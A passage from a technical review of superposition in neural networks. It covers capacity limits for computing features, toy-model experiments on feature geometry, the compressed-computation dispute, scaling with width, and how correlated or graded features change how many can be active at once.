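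A network can imitate a logical circuit of many steps by alternating AND layers with correction layers. For a circuit with m features at every step, the network uses two layers per step and a width of order m^(2/3)·k², up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues call the proof a sketch and its supporting material a draft, so the exact exponents may change.

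The circuit must also keep the number of active features at or below k at every step. Computing the AND of every pair quickly exceeds this limit. Ten active features make 45 ANDs true, and those 45 make 990 true at the next step. A deep network can use this scheme only if it computes selected combinations, most of which are false on any one input.

There is some evidence that language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which changes to an activation vector barely affected the output until they passed a certain size. Borobia and colleagues mention a later perturbation study that reports that large language models correct specific features.

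### A limit from counting tasks

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first limit on how many features a layer can compute. The proof counts possible tasks and ignores interference. A task is an ordered list of pairs of features whose ANDs the network has to output. For example, four features form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered lists of two different ANDs. With a fixed architecture, each task needs different parameter values, so the parameters need at least 30 settings, which takes at least five bits.

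Let q be the number of ANDs on the list. There are at least q! such lists, so specifying one requires on the order of q log q bits. A layer with d inputs and d neurons has d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, d² must be at least on the order of q log q. So d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features, although the number they can store grows exponentially with d.

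The argument holds for any activation function, because it assumes nothing about what the network does with its parameters. It also holds when the network gets a fixed fraction of the test inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below half. To show this, Adler and Shavit select a large set of tasks, any two of which have different correct answers on many inputs. Two such tasks can't share a parameter setting, because one set of outputs can't be mostly right for both.

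At d = 4,096, d² is about 16.8 million and the natural logarithm of d is 8.3, so the limit is about two million computed features. The formula omits constants that significantly affect this estimate. If every weight in one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix held a single usable bit, counting bits directly would give a limit of about 0.9 million ANDs. With 16 usable bits per weight, the limit would be about 12 million. An MLP layer with 16,384 neurons has eight times as many weights, including those that write back to the residual stream, and its limit at 16 bits per weight would be about 86 million. Trained weights probably don't use all of their bits, so the real limits are probably lower.

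### How close a construction comes

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach their limit. These networks compute q ANDs without errors, using on the order of √q log q neurons and a constant number of layers. With 4,096 neurons, that gives about 120,000 ANDs, again ignoring constant factors.

Adler and Shavit's construction differs from Hänni and colleagues' mainly in assigning a random group of neurons to each output rather than to each input feature, at least for inputs that take part in few ANDs. For example, the features "French" and "code" both connect to the group for "French AND code", each neuron has a bias of −1, and a readout averages over the group. Groups for different ANDs overlap, which causes weak false activity. A second round of averaging spreads this activity thinly enough for a threshold to remove it. Features that take part in more than q^(1/4) ANDs would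 cause too much interference in this arrangement, so the construction handles them separately.

The ceiling limits how many different ANDs a layer can compute, not how many can be true at once. The basic construction allows at most two active input features, so at most one AND is true at a time. Adler and Shavit extend it to k active inputs, but the required width grows by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log m. For k = 10, k·2ᵏ is 10,240. This rapid growth is probably a weakness of the construction rather than a real limit, since Hänni and colleagues need only a factor of k² for approximate circuits. The counting argument can't show which it is because it uses only two active inputs.

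The all-pairs construction can compute far more than two million features without contradicting the limit. "Compute every pair" is a single task, so the network needs no parameters to specify which task it is doing. By the m^(2/3) rule, a layer of width 4,096 handles 260,000 features, which form 34 billion pairs. If later computation needs a particular two million of those pairs, some weights still have to select them. Hänni and colleagues leave this selection to the readouts, whose weights don't count towards the width.

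Requiring the outputs in a fixed order also contributes to the limit. If the network may output the right ANDs in any order and make some errors, Adler and Shavit's bound drops to order q bits. This raises the ceiling to order d², as long as the list contains no more than half of all pairs.

### No errors, or few errors on average

The number of active features appears again in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (2026), a version of *The Ball and the Box*. Li, Jiang and colleagues give every pair of features its own threshold unit, so neurons are never scarce, and ask how wide the stored vector must be. Both the feature directions and the set of k active features are random.

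The unit for "French AND code" adds the readings of the two features. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and the unit signals an AND when the sum exceeds a bias. The obvious bias is 1.5, the midpoint between 1 and 2. Two natural standards for success are that the expected number of wrong units approaches zero, or that the probability that no unit is wrong approaches one. When the dictionary is so large that log k is negligible next to log m, the required widths are 16, 8, 4 and 2 times k log m. The last two columns give the largest k for a million features at a width of 4,096, first using these multiples and then using the fuller formulas.

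| Standard | Bias | Required width | Largest k, simple | Largest k, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected errors near zero | midpoint | 16 k log m | 18 | 15 |
| almost never any error | midpoint | 8 k log m | 37 | 17 |
| expected errors near zero | optimised | 4 k log m | 74 | 23 |
| almost never any error | optimised | 2 k log m | 148 | 24 |

The factor of 16 comes from pairs with exactly one active feature. There are about km of these pairs, and each fails if its noise exceeds 1/2. The noise in the sum of two readings has a standard deviation of √(2k/d), so the chance of failure is roughly exp(−d/(16k)). The expected number of failures is km times this, which falls below one when d exceeds 16k log(km). That threshold is close to 16k log m when k is small compared with m.

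The constant 8 comes from the individual readings. The km sums all use the same m − k inactive readings, the largest of which is about √((2k log m)/d). This maximum stays below 1/2 if d exceeds 8k log m. The active readings are noisy too, but there are only k of them, so their extreme values matter less.

Moving the bias from 1.5 towards 2 nearly doubles the margin for pairs with one active feature. The required width is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so 16 becomes 4 and 8 becomes 2. True pairs then have a much smaller margin, but there are only k(k − 1)/2 of them, so there are fewer chances to fail.

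Keeping the average number of errors low can require twice the width needed to make any error very unlikely, because errors come in bursts. If one inactive feature has an unusually high reading, its sums with many active features can all exceed the bias at once. Suppose one input in 1,000 produces 10,000 errors and the rest produce none. Then 99.9% of inputs are handled perfectly, but the average is ten errors per input. Lowering that average requires extra width to make the bad inputs rarer. In one of the simulations, with 1,024 active features and an unrealistically large dictionary, all 4,096 random draws were free of errors, yet the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per draw.

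At realistic sizes, the choice between the two standards matters less than the simple multiples suggest. For a million features, all four versions of the fuller formula give k between 15 and 24, though even these are only first-order approximations. The bias still matters a lot near the limit. With k = 1,024, m = k⁴ and a width 35% above the estimated threshold for the optimised bias, 3,984 of 4,096 draws had no errors with the optimised bias, compared with two with the midpoint bias.

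Li and colleagues also compare the width needed to compute ANDs with the width needed only to recover the stored features. In the limit of a very large dictionary, the two widths are the same to first order. But when the number of features m equals k⁴, where k is the number active (about 32 for a million features), recovery needs a width of 18k log k and pairwise AND needs 50k log k. These figures assume the active features are chosen at random. If someone chooses them to cause errors, the required width grows with k², as it does for reading.

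### The dispute over compressed computation

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Elhage and colleagues had already trained a small network to compute absolute values in superposition, and later researchers looked for a clearer case.

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions, each the ReLU of one of 100 inputs that are mostly zero. If each neuron computed one function, the network would get 50 functions right and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this approach would give. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

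Bhagat and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network had a residual connection, which carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, and stored them along random directions that overlapped slightly. They showed that training this network was equivalent to training a plain network on a different target, ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The network could reduce its error by fitting the mixing term, without computing any extra ReLUs.

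The advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues removed the mixing, and also when they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. When they varied the strength of the mixing, the advantage first grew and then shrank. These curves come from single training runs, as they point out, and the exact mechanism remains unclear. But the original comparison no longer supports the claim that the network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

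In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then got a shared solution by changing the loss. They removed the residual connection, so the target was just the 100 ReLUs. The network learned only half the functions when trained on the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.

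The power determines whether an error of 1 on one function and 0 on another is better than an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28, so ignoring one function is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so sharing is better. Every tested power above 2, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

The trained network resembles the random-subset construction. Each input strongly activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responds strongly to 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights approximately invert this code. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the input, the researchers moved the activity produced by one input onto the neurons that another input strongly activates. The network's largest output then switched to the second input in every pair they tested.

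The best alternative without shared neurons had 26 times the trained network's loss. Hand-built networks using similar codes came within about 12% of the trained loss, but only when the researchers kept the overlaps between codes small. With random codes and no such adjustment, the loss was 1.9 times as high. This is good evidence that the network shares its neurons, although sharing makes its outputs less accurate. Shi and colleagues report that the outputs rise only about 0.81 times as fast as they should, because shrinking every output also reduces the interference.

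The result is also modest compared with the theory. The network computes two functions per neuron, but each function depends on a single input, so the network never has to detect a combination of inputs. Each input is active 2% of the time, so two are active on average, and five or more are active in only about 5% of training examples.

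## What small trained networks do

The networks in the compressed-computation dispute had to calculate new values from their inputs. In most experiments with known features, the network has the easier task of rebuilding a list of features after passing it through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. The experimenter invents the features, and so knows how many exist and which are active. The trained weights show which arrangement of directions the network learned.

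### The 2022 toy model

The standard version of this experiment comes from Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. Each training input is a list z of m strengths. Every strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A layer of width d stores the vector x = Wz, where column i of the matrix W is the direction aᵢ, and the network rebuilds the list as

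ReLU(Wᵀx + b) = ReLU(WᵀWz + b)

This is a thresholded readout along each feature's own direction, and the list b holds a separate bias for each feature. The loss is the sum of each feature's squared error multiplied by its importance. Training adjusts W and b to lower this loss, which does not specify how many features to keep.

In one experiment, the layer had 5 dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version of the network without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, the network did the same when every feature was always active, but as features became rarer, it started to store more than five along overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so when features were rarer still. A network with 80 features and 20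 dimensions behaved the same way. Squared error was enough to produce sharing here, but not in the compressed-computation experiments.

### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and a width of 2, the feature directions can be drawn on a plane. When all five features are always active, the trained network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is active on 20% of inputs, the network stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops the least important one. At 10%, it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

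The change comes from how often features are active together. When each feature is active 20% of the time, 26% of inputs have two or more active features. At 10%, only 8% do. As features become rarer, inputs with exactly one active feature account for a growing share of the loss. On those inputs the ReLU removes all negative interference, so opposite pairs cause no error.

A pentagon makes errors because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. One feature at strength 1 gives both of its neighbours a false reading of 0.31, for a total squared error of 0.19. Arranging four of the features in two pairs and dropping the fifth would do almost as well. If the features were equally important, the active feature would be the dropped one a fifth of the time, for an average squared error of 0.2.

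The bias makes the pentagon the better arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that these networks learn a slightly negative bias, which cuts off the false readings, and lengthen the directions to compensate. For example, with a bias of −0.2 and directions with a squared length of 1.2, a feature at strength 1 still reads 1, its neighbours read 0.17, and the error falls to 0.06.

The layer can store five features, but it can only be relied on to keep one active at a time. If two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, each has an output of only 0.19 before any bias is added, while the inactive feature between them has an output of 0.62. Two neighbours can be active together, because both have outputs of 1.31 and the other three outputs are negative. The layer therefore handles five of the ten possible pairs and fails on the other five.

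The pentagon also depends on the features being equally frequent. When the researchers made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature no longer had a direction. Gradient descent often missed the best arrangement in two dimensions, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

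### Why the changes are sudden

The researchers trained networks with two features and one dimension to see when a network drops a feature and when it makes two features share a dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often each feature was active from 100% of the time down to 1%. Each network either dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The outcome changed abruptly as importance and activity varied.

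Whether a network does better to drop one of two features or store both as an opposite pair depends on their relative importance and on p, the probability that each is active. If one feature has importance 1 and the other has importance I, dropping the second adds a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), its importance times its variance. An opposite pair produces errors only when both features are active. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, which gives a total loss of (1 + I)p²/6. With equal importance, sharing has the lower loss when p is below 0.57. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing has the lower loss only when p is below 0.16. The two loss curves cross at an angle, so the best arrangement changes abruptly even though its loss changes continuously.

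These boundaries hold only for these candidate arrangements. Shi and colleagues mention a later calculation by Tom McGrath, who found another regime in the version without a bias. When two important features are active often enough, they can end up with nearly the same direction, and the network outputs a blend of the two.

Larger networks formed the same small shapes. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the trained directions split into small groups, each occupying its own few dimensions. Opposite pairs were the most common group over a wide range of activity levels. Triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted) also appeared. The researchers thought these shapes might partly be a peculiarity of the toy model.

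Features in different groups don't interfere, so grouping affects how many can be active at once. A 30-dimensional layer filled with opposite pairs stores 60 features and can keep up to 30 of them active, as long as no two belong to the same pair. If the active features are chosen at random, a set of five contains no opposite pair 83% of the time, and a set of ten only 41% of the time.

Deliberately chosen inputs can do much more damage than random ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2022 experiments also tested perturbations that were designed to exploit the overlaps and were at most a tenth as long as an average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these perturbations.

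### The share of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues needed a measure of how much of the layer each feature gets. They called it feature dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity. For feature i it is

Cᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / (the sum over all features j of ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²)

The sum includes the feature itself, so a direction that is perpendicular to all the others has a share of 1. A dropped feature has a share of 0. For directions of length 1, the common shapes give:

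| Arrangement | Sum of squared overlaps | Share of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 | 2 |

In each row the total equals the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. It can never be more. To prove this, let M be the d × d matrix formed by adding up aⱼaⱼᵀ over all features, so that the sum of squared overlaps for feature i is aᵢᵀMaᵢ. If the directions span the layer, M has an inverse, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

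(aᵢᵀaᵢ)² ≤ (aᵢᵀMaᵢ)(aᵢᵀM⁻¹aᵢ)

Dividing both sides by aᵢᵀMaᵢ shows that the share Cᵢ is at most aᵢᵀM⁻¹aᵢ, which statisticians call the leverage of feature i. The leverages of all m features add up to the trace of M⁻¹M. That is the trace of the d × d identity matrix, which is d, so the shares add up to at most d. (If the directions span fewer dimensions, the same argument gives that smaller number.)

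A layer therefore has a fixed total to divide among its features, and a million features in 4,096 dimensions get an average share of at most 0.004. Features with such small shares may still be readable, because the share measures something narrower than readability. Scherlis and colleagues note that if the features are independent with equal variance, the share equals the squared correlation between a feature's strength and its plain linear reading. French and code, which shared one dimension, each have a share of 1/2, which was also the best R² of any linear readout there.

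In the million-feature layer, a plain linear readout explains about 0.4% of a feature's variance whether 25 or 100 features are active. Applying a threshold gives almost no errors with 25 active features but hundreds with 100. The fraction of variance explained depends only on the feature directions, so it can't be used to determine how many features the layer can keep active.

### When half a dimension is worth having

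Scherlis and colleagues asked when a network should give a feature only a fraction of a dimension. Their toy model approximates a single sum, v₁z₁² + v₂z₂² + …, instead of reconstructing its inputs. Here zᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. The model computes d weighted sums of the features, squares each one, and adds the squares together with a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

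The answer depends on the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of such a feature, which is high when the feature is usually zero and occasionally large. A Gaussian variable has κ = 3. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then takes one of two opposite values, has κ = 1/p.

In this model the interference term in the loss splits into one part for each feature, and each part depends only on that feature's share C and the length of its direction. With the best length for each share, a feature with share C avoids this fraction of the loss that dropping it would cause:

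(κ − 1)C / ((κ − 3)C + 2)

| Feature | Kurtosis | Loss avoided with half a dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, always active | 1.8 | 29% |
| Gaussian, always active | 3 | 50% |
| Two opposite values, active 20% of the time | 5 | 67% |
| Two opposite values, active 1% of the time | 100 | 98% |

Below a kurtosis of 3, half a dimension gives a feature less than half the benefit of a full one, so the best network gives its d dimensions to the d most important features and drops the rest. Above 3, half a dimension gives more than half the benefit, so the network does better when two features of similar importance share. At a kurtosis of 100, features can share even when one is almost 50 times as important as another. Features above that range of importance each get their own dimension, and those below it get none.

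The threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic model. Scherlis and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with other activation functions and report that the same three outcomes appeared in much the same places, but the geometry changed. The quadratic model puts its features into one large group in which any of them can interfere with one another, while the ReLU model forms small, separate groups. Arrangements such as the pentagon are therefore specific to a particular readout and loss.

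### Loss and width

For networks with thousands of features, the total error is easier to study than individual shapes. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a close variant of the 2022 model with up to 10,240 features. Some features appeared much more often than others, and inputs had one active feature on average. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights a little at every step. With strong decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions. Negative decay pulled every direction towards length 1, so nearly all features kept a direction.

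With little superposition, the error came almost entirely from dropped features and depended on how frequent those were. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss should fall as width to the power −0.2, so doubling the width reduces it by only 13%. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the width, for a wide range of frequency patterns, though it fell faster for a steep one. Squared error grows with the squared overlap between two feature directions, which averages about 1/d in a crowded layer (the minimum set by the Welch bound is not much lower).

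Liu and colleagues then compared the prediction with four families of open language models. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the last matrix in the network, which turns the final activation vector into a score for every token. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the toy model predicts 1.

The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that interference is why larger models have lower loss. The analysis covers only the head, while most of the features that interest interpretability researchers would be in the intermediate layers. It also uses tokens as a convenient stand-in for features, and the toy model's squared error is a different loss from the one language models train on. Other theories of scaling also predict power laws, and wider models usually have more layers and parameters too.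 Shi and colleagues suggest testing the explanation more directly by checking whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

The exponent also can't be used to infer how many features are active. Liu and colleagues report that the average number of active features doesn't affect how the loss scales with width, so the exponent could be the same with ten active features or a thousand.

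### From partial to full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that toy models with strong superposition give every feature a direction only above a certain width. Earlier analyses of large toy models had assumed that strong superposition was enough. The experiments used 10,000 features with equal importance and, in the main experiment, equal frequency. An average of 50 features were active on each input, with strengths between 0 and 2.

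In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of normal length and the other with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The network still stored more features than it had dimensions, so this was incomplete superposition. The fraction of features represented rose with layer width without a jump, and layers at or above a critical width represented all 10,000.

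A feature is worth representing when the interference it brings costs less than leaving it out. Leaving it out costs the same at any width, whereas interference shrinks as the layer gets wider and grows with the number of active features. Balancing the two gives a critical width of order

k log(m/k)

where k is now the average active count. For 50 active features out of 10,000 this expression is about 265, with an unknown constant in front. Networks trained with other values of k followed the same curve. It also explains why Liu and colleagues could see the 1/d law so widely. With one active feature out of 10,240 the expression is only about 9, so nearly any layer would be wide enough, at least for features of similar frequency.

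The error behaves differently on the two sides. Far below the critical width, most of it comes from dropped features. It grows in proportion to k and barely depends on the width. Far above, it comes from interference, falls as 1/d, and grows almost as k². Relative to a network that stores nothing, the formula for wide layers gives an error of

k log(m/k) / (2d)

With 10,000 features and a width of 1,000, that is 3% for 10 active features, 13% for 50 and 23% for 100. The decline is gradual, with no threshold at which the layer fails.

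The critical width has the same form as the width that a sparse search needs, even though the network reads its features with a single ReLU. For a million features, setting the critical width to 4,096 gives k ≈ 545, more than ten times the value of about 45 at which a threshold readout of random directions produces its first false alarm. But full representation is a much lower standard than reliable reading. It means only that every feature has a direction worth keeping, and around the critical width, the error on a represented feature is about as large as the error from ignoring it.

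When some features are more frequent than others, the critical width rises because the rarest features are the last to get a direction. The loss falls because frequent features take up more of the layer and receive less interference. Guo and colleagues tested only moderate differences in frequency and a narrow kind of correlation. Prieto and colleagues found that interference between related features sometimes helps, so real correlations can change these results. Language models may have a similar critical width. Sarkar and Deka (2026), cited by Guo and colleagues, trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss levelled off when the width was below a threshold of the same form.

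### Holding on to earlier inputs

The toy models described so far process one input at a time. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a single vector forward, so features from earlier steps take up space in that vector alongside the current ones. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies how recurrent networks use this space.

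Their task is to repeat each input after a fixed delay. With a delay of two steps, the network has to hold the features of the current step and of the two before it, and it has to keep their ages apart so that each comes out at the right time. A feature that needs one direction without a delay now needs three, one for each age. Shi and colleagues list how many features the analysed networks kept in a two-dimensional layer:

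| Delay | Features kept | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

The number of directions stays between four and six, so remembering features for longer seems to leave room for fewer different features. The networks tended either to keep a feature through all the required ages or to drop it. At zero delay, the five features form a pentagon.

While the network holds a feature for later output, the feature's direction can point away from the readout. Its contribution to the output is then negative, and the ReLU removes it. The network only has to rotate the direction towards the readout when the feature is due. Sharma and colleagues report that networks trained on rare features use this region, where stored features don't interfere with the output. Networks trained on frequent features behave almost like linear networks, and the transition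 between the two behaviours is sharp.

These results come from very small networks, although Sharma and colleagues also ran the delay task at widths of up to 100. The results are also selected, since only 8% to 54% of the trained models, depending on the sweep, showed the geometries in the analysis. Transformers are under less of this pressure because they keep a separate vector for every token.

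### Mixed neurons in a layer with room to spare

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are often the first sign of superposition that researchers notice in a real network, but they can also appear when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, using networks with at least as many dimensions as features. As Shi and colleagues describe the result, the random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features. Training with noise, or with a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then keep those features on the same neuron.

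Features may often share a neuron by accident. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 26 neurons would end up with two or more features and about 37 with none. Even with 1,000 neurons, around five pairs of features would share a neuron. Real training isn't this random, but the calculation shows that features can share a neuron while other neurons are unused, so mixed neurons are weak evidence of crowding.

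The two explanations predict different effects from widening a layer. Features that share a neuron for lack of room should separate, while accidental collisions should become less common but not disappear. For a layer of fixed width, Shi and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring a readout to recover more features than the layer has dimensions. This is easy to check in toy models because the experimenter has the full list of features, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

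## How the kind of feature changes the count

The theorems and most of the toy networks cover the simplest kind of feature, which has one direction and turns on independently of the others. Language models also represent quantities, topics that tend to come up together, positions on a circle, and properties that belong to one object and not another. Each of these changes how much of the network's capacity an active feature uses, and some of them make it unclear what to count toward k.

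### Counting in bits

Counting bits gives a limit that doesn't depend on directions or readouts. Suppose that 100 of a million on/off features are active and every set of 100 is equally likely. Specifying which 100 are active takes about 1,470 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets. If each active feature also has one of 256 strengths, specifying the strengths takes another 800 bits, 8 for each feature.

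Shi and colleagues give a matching limit for the layer. Suppose that every entry of the activation vector lies between −R and R, and that two values are distinguishable only if they differ by at least δ. The vector can then carry at most

d · log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

bits. As δ shrinks to zero, this limit goes to infinity at any width, as in the binary-digit example, so it only matters when precision is limited or there is noise. For a width of 4,096 and a dictionary of a million, the formula allows these active counts:

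| Distinguishable values per entry | Bits in the vector | On/off features | Features with 8-bit strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 310 | 190 |
| 16 | 16,384 | 1,500 | 830 |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 7,800 | 3,700 |

The last row, for 16-bit numbers, allows more active on/off features than the layer has dimensions. Even the count in the first row is far above the limit of about 45 for a threshold readout of random directions in the same layer. The number of bits therefore sets only a loose upper limit, and the readout normally sets a much lower one.

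### The price of a strength

Recording an 8-bit strength for each active feature takes only about half as many bits as identifying the features, but the need to read those strengths accurately greatly reduces how many features can be active. With random directions, the linear reading of a feature has an error of about √(k/d) when the other features are at full strength. Keeping that error below ε limits the number of active features, k, to ε²d, so halving the permitted error cuts k by a factor of four. At a width d of 4,096, an error of 0.1 allows 41 active features and an error of 0.05 allows ten. An 8-bit scale has steps of about 0.004, and a single other active feature typically shifts the reading by four steps. A sparse search avoids this problem when the vector has no noise.

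Graded features are also harder to detect. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict their theorems to strengths of 0 and 1 because a feature with a strength close to zero is nearly impossible to tell from an absent one. Suppose 50 features are active with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Weak features interfere less, so the noise falls from 0.110 to 0.064. A threshold of 0.30 produces about one false alarm among a million features but misses about 15 of the 50 active ones. With ten active features, the threshold can drop to 0.14, and the readout misses one or two.

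### A whole text in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a single vector can deliver to a trained language model. They froze the model's weights, placed one trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted each token of the text from the vector and the tokens before it. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with a width of 4,096, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy. With random words, which the model can't guess from context, one vector was enough for 792 tokens.

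The two figures are much closer when measured in bits. The vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about the text by about 4,870 bits for books, 4,770 for fan fiction published after the model's training, and 4,540 for random words. So the vector seems to have a roughly fixed capacity, and predictable text uses less of it per token. That capacity is about 7% of the 65,536 bits that 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold. It would be enough to specify which 380 or so features out of a million are active.

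Most of this capacity remains under a stricter test. The 99% figure comes from tests where the model always receives the correct preceding tokens. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that when the model generates the text by itself, one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Their vectors for 1,568 tokens scored 99.96% with the correct tokens supplied, but only 40% without them. They then lengthened the text one token at a time, readjusting the vector after each addition until the model reproduced everything perfectly, and reached 1,438 tokens on average.

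But the 1,438 recoverable tokens are not a count of active features. The model produces the tokens one at a time, using all of its layers and taking the earlier tokens as extra input, whereas k refers to a single vector in one layer.

The number of tokens a vector can hold also depends heavily on the model that decodes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. A vector of the same width then held 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 for the full model.

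The tokens don't have fixed directions in the vector either. Vectors optimised for the same text with different learning rates were equally good but nearly perpendicular to each other. If each token had its own direction, as features do in the standard picture, these vectors should have been similar.

Packed vectors also interfere with the model's normal work. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion where guessing gives 25%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% normally and 41% with a packed vector added before the original text. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored the score. On a test that required written answers, the packed vector reduced accuracy to almost zero, while a random vector did little harm. The packed vector seems to steer the model towards one output without giving it features it can use for other tasks.

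### Features that occur together

The figure of 1,470 bits assumes that any 100 of the million features can be active together. If the features came in 100,000 groups of ten, and the features in each group were always active together, 100 active features would be ten active groups, and naming those would take only 144 bits. Real features are less predictable than this, but many do occur together.

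A layer can make interference helpful when features occur together. For example, if two words always appear together, the layer can give them the same direction with a length of 1/√2. When both are present, each word contributes 1/2 to its own reading and 1/2 to the other's, so both readings are 1. In the usual account, the half from the other word would be interference.

Prieto and colleagues explain the general case, treating the strengths of all m features as one list. If correlations confine these lists to a subspace with no more dimensions than the layer's d, the layer can store the position in that subspace, and a linear readout recovers every strength exactly. The interference on feature i is then (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)zᵢ, which is the part of the reading that its own direction doesn't supply. Any number of features can be active at once, even more than d, because they can't all vary separately.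 The directions can also be shorter, since their squared lengths add up to d, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires nearly unit length for each of the m features. Weight decay therefore favours the correlated arrangement.

They tested this with the kind of network behind the December and Christmas example, using the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". The network relied heavily on related words to detect "Beatles". It barely registered the word alone, but its R² for the word was above 0.5 in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reading in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

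The same mechanism produces clusters and circles. At a width of 200, words of similar kinds, such as verbs, names and sports terms, formed clusters. These weakened at a width of 800 and came back when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle because January appears more often with February and December than with August. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though none of their directions were perpendicular.

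In one network with a width of 800, the 522 most frequent words passed a recovery threshold of 0.5 with a linear readout, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear one. In total, the network represented 4,595 words in 800 dimensions by this measure, although the threshold is lenient. How a network arranges correlated features also depends on the width of the layer. With 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged them in a circle at widths below 6 and in opposite pairs at widths from 6 to 10. At a width of 12, each feature got its own dimension.

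When features are correlated, a layer can keep more of them active at once in a familiar combination than in an unusual one. A passage full of words that normally accompany "Beatles" raises the reading for "Beatles" even when that word is absent, and the ReLU has to suppress the error. In the extreme case, the layer can no longer distinguish the features. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features in their toy models sometimes merged into one.

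The typical-case bounds assume independence, so correlations can make them too pessimistic or too optimistic. Prieto and colleagues don't offer a complete theory of when correlations help or hurt.

### A thousand cities or two coordinates

Some arrangements look like the circle of months but don't come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of cities from the 1,000 most populous in the United States to predict whether one city was north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of the other. No pair occurred more than once, so the network couldn't learn which cities tend to appear together. It still learned a map, and a linear probe fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

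One could describe the network as having 1,000 on/off features, such as "this is Seattle", with one active for each city (m = 1,000, k = 1). One could also describe it as having two graded features, the north–south and east–west coordinates, with both active for every city (m = 2, k = 2).

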